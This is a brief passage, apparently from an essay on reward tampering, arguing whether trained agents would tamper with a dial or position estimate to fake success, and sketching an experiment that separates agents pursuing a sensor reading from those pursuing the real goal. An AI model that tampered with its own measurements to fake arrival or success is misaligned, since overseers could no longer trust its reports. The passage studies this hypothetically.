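The analysis concerns which actions would earn reward, and a trained agent may not take them. An agent that never turned a dial in training has had no chance to learn that doing so brings reward, and would probably ignore the dial. The navigation agents that stopped too early could not tamper with their position estimates, so their mistakes are not evidence that they would have used tampering to fake their arrival.

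An experimenter could separate the two kinds of agent by turning the dial in full view of an agent that has learned what the dial does. An agent that pursues the reading would stop at 3, and one that pursues the cell would carry on to 8. The experimenter could still mislead the second agent by erasing its memory of the dial being turned, and it would then stop at 3 too. Powers, who held that perception is what organisms control, could say that the second agent also controls a perception, one calculated from its memory as well as its sensor.
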